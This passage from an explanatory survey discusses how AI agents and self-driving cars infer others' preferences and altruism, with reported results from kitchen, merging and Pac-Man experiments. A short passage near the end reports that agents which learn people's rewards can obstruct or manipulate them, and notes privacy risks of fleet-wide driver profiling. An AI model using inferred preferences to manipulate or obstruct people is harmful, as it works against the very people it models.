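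The altruism estimates are less precise than they look in the table. If random guessing means picking any level from −5 to 5, the range allowed in the experiments, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6. In the kitchen, the error was 0.008, or a typical miss of about 0.26, but the chefs' true levels all lay between −0.25 and 0, so assuming that every chef was selfish would have been more accurate. The AI partner did well because the method had correctly inferred what the chefs wanted.

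The method also needs a lot of data. The kitchen test used 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each, and the observer knew exactly how the kitchen worked. The recorded agents followed the kind of noisy equilibrium that the method assumes, so the results don't show how well it would work on people.

The most important assumption is that the agents already know one another's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and point out that otherwise behaviour would change as the agents learned. Colleagues in a kitchen may nearly meet this assumption, but strangers on a motorway don't. A driver who is willing to make room may not do so because she doesn't realise that another driver wants to merge, and the method would count this as selfishness.

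*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) drops this assumption by modelling what each agent believes about the others. It tests the method on two simulated rescuers because real people's reward functions are unknown, so the inferred ones couldn't be checked against them.

### Estimating a driver's orientation from motion

Self-driving cars have to make do with a few seconds of movement. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimate a driver's SVO angle as follows:

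1. They learn what drivers value, such as progress and comfort, from recorded traffic.
2. For each possible angle, they predict the path that the driver would take if every driver chose the best response to the others.
3. They compare these paths with the driver's actual movements and favour the angle that matches best.
4. They use that angle to predict what the driver will do next.

They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on a US motorway. The baseline treated other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

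| Model of the other drivers | Squared error in predicted position |
|---|---|
| Obstacles that stay in lane | 1.000 |
| Everyone selfish | 0.947 |
| Best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The reported 25% improvement includes the benefit of modelling drivers as responding to one another at all. Compared with the selfish model, updated angles reduced the error by about 20%. These are squared errors, so the typical distance between predicted and actual positions fell by only about 11%, which is still useful when cars are a few metres apart.

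The updated angle did better than the best fixed one because drivers' apparent orientations changed within a single merge. In one example, the driver in the lane looked selfish at first, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then selfish again after closing it. The angle may describe what the driver is doing at the moment rather than the driver's character, which is unlikely to have changed twice in a few seconds. Since only the angle varies during the estimation, it also can't separate altruism from the driver's other preferences, so a driver who likes long gaps could look generous.

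Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. This could reflect the situation more than the people, because the same person merges on one trip and makes room on another.

In a simulated merge where the other driver's true angle was 80°, the estimate was poor until the two cars began to interact strongly. It then quickly became accurate, but drifted from the true value after the merge. A car can therefore learn a driver's orientation only while it is already interacting strongly with that driver.

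Later researchers have extended the approach. *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) continually re-estimates a human driver's angle from recent movements and uses it to control a self-driving car. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* estimates a similar measure from left turns across traffic. It finds that this measure also improves prediction, and that people express it differently as an encounter develops. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) combines real-time estimates with a method for generating possible paths, and predicts recorded motorway traffic better than existing methods.

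*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) addresses the problem of taste more directly, by treating a driver's personal objectives and SVO category as separate unknowns. Tests on recorded traffic support using estimates of both for prediction, but can't show whether using them would improve traffic flow.

### Inferring a reward, then caring about it

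Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put an inferred reward directly into the agent's own. Their agent watches another agent, infers what it wants, and rescales the result to the same overall size as its own reward. It then maximises:

k × own reward + (1 − k) × other's inferred reward

The share k that an agent gives its own reward rises when an action would leave the other agent much better off than itself, and falls when the other would be much worse off. In a version of the video game Pac-Man, k averaged 0.27 when Pac-Man was about to harm a ghost, so the ghost's reward counted about 2.7 times as much as Pac-Man's own. When the ghost was about to kill Pac-Man, k was 0.86 and the ghost's reward counted only 0.16 times as much, so Pac-Man could be sympathetic without letting the ghost eat him.

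Sympathetic agents harmed the ghost less often than selfish ones and won more games, perhaps because always avoiding the ghost is simpler to learn. But the inferred rewards were odd. In the smallest maze, the ghost's reward was −290 for being harmed and −257 for taking an ordinary step, so walking was almost as bad as being attacked.

The 2024 follow-up by Senadeera and colleagues shows how such errors affect behaviour. In one game, the sympathetic agent inferred that the other agent disliked having a door opened, although the other agent needed to go through it. The sympathetic agent opened the door in 17% of episodes, compared with 9% for a selfish agent. In another game, the sympathetic agent failed to infer that the other agent disliked being harmed. It harmed the other agent in 45% of episodes, compared with 50% for a selfish agent.

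The new method, EMOTE, learns to translate the other agent's situation into one that the agent would value the same way, for example by imagining the other's coloured pellets as its own. It opened the door in up to 40% of episodes and reduced harm to 24% or less, though the margins of error are wide. EMOTE allows for different tastes, unlike the self-referenced agents of Mohamed and colleagues, which judge others' outcomes by their own tastes. But it needs the two agents' goals to correspond, so it would struggle if one collected objects and the other explored. In both studies the other agents followed fixed policies, so they never changed their behaviour in response.

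### When inference is worth the trouble

The hardest part of inferring people's preferences is separating their altruism from their own tastes. An agent often doesn't need to do this. For example, it can predict what drivers will do without knowing their reasons. The separation matters mainly when an agent can learn what someone wants only by watching them with other people, or when it has to predict how they will treat a new partner.

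An agent has the most reason to estimate others' altruism when it needs protection from selfish partners. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent whose altruism weight on each partner is the probability that the partner is the same kind of agent. The weight starts at 0.5, and the remaining probability might be split equally between selfish and unconditionally altruistic partners. If helping takes 1 from the agent's reward and adds 3 to its partner's, the agent helps when the weight is above 1/3, so it helps at first. Suppose agents act by mistake 5% of the time. If the partner then refuses to help, the weight drops to about 0.09 and the agent stops helping. If the partner helps, the weight rises to about 0.66.

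In simulated evolution, this agent outcompeted simpler strategies in most conditions and sustained cooperation when mistakes were more common. It recognised selfish partners quickly but was slow to tell unconditional altruists from agents like itself. This slowness may be fortunate, because the agent's formula gives no weight to a partner once it is sure that the partner is an unconditional altruist. The agent knew every payoff, so it had to infer only how much others cared, not what they wanted.

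A car on a motorway has much less evidence about other drivers' preferences. Suppose generous drivers make room 60% of the time and selfish ones 30%, and both are equally common. Even after seeing a driver make room three times in a row, a car should be only 89% confident that the driver is generous. In a short encounter, it may not see the driver make this choice even once. Valiente and colleagues add that drivers change their behaviour in response to the vehicles around them, so an estimate can quickly go out of date.

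Estimating others' preferences with a wrong model of their behaviour can be worse than having no estimate. Zhou and colleagues warn that game-theoretic predictions are very sensitive to wrong assumptions about how other drivers make decisions. For example, a car that assumes everyone has seen it will mistake a distracted driver for a selfish one.

A manufacturer could make up for short encounters by pooling records from its whole fleet and recognising drivers by their number plates. But this would create a file on how considerate each driver is, which insurers and employers might want to see. Drivers who never agreed to take part would have no easy way to correct it.

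Knowing what people want also makes it easier to work against them. Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their AI kitchen partner at altruism levels from 8 to −8, and it was about as good at obstructing a chef as a partner that knew the chef's true rewards. Valiente and colleagues cite earlier work in which cars learned a reward function for human drivers and could then manipulate them. Avoiding inference makes it harder to target a particular person's weaknesses, but it doesn't remove the risk of manipulation, since Valiente and colleagues' own cars also learn to influence human drivers.

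Inferring preferences therefore suits agents that meet the same few partners repeatedly and can see them with different people. It is most useful when those partners want different things, as in a household, a kitchen or a small team. Altruism without inference suits brief meetings between strangers who want roughly the same thing, such as a safe merge.

### Combining the two approaches

A designer could keep inferred altruism out of the car's reward but still use observations to predict what other drivers will do. The reward would depend on outcomes such as delays and crashes, with a weight chosen in advance. The predictions would start from how drivers behave on average and change with evidence, so the car would treat a driver it knew nothing about as average.

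Suppose a car on a slip road gains 2 by merging if the driver behind yields, loses 10 by merging if that driver doesn't, and gets 0 by waiting. It should merge only if it is more than 83% sure that the driver will yield. If 60% of drivers yield, it should wait. Now suppose the driver drops back slightly, which 80% of yielding drivers do but only 10% of the others. The probability of yielding rises to 92%, and the car should merge. The decision is the same whether the driver is generous, likes long gaps or is slowing down for the next exit.

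Inferring preferences could also improve the social part of the reward when people's goals differ. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method averages over a list of things that others might want, weighted by probability, but doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. They could come from observed behaviour. For instance, if a car in the next lane starts to indicate, its driver is more likely to want to leave at the next exit, so the reward would give more weight to helping the driver get there.

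The agent would use estimates of altruism only with partners it meets often. Even then, a designer could set a minimum weight for every partner and prevent the estimates from affecting safety. An agent that wrongly judged someone selfish might stop doing them favours, but it would still brake for them.
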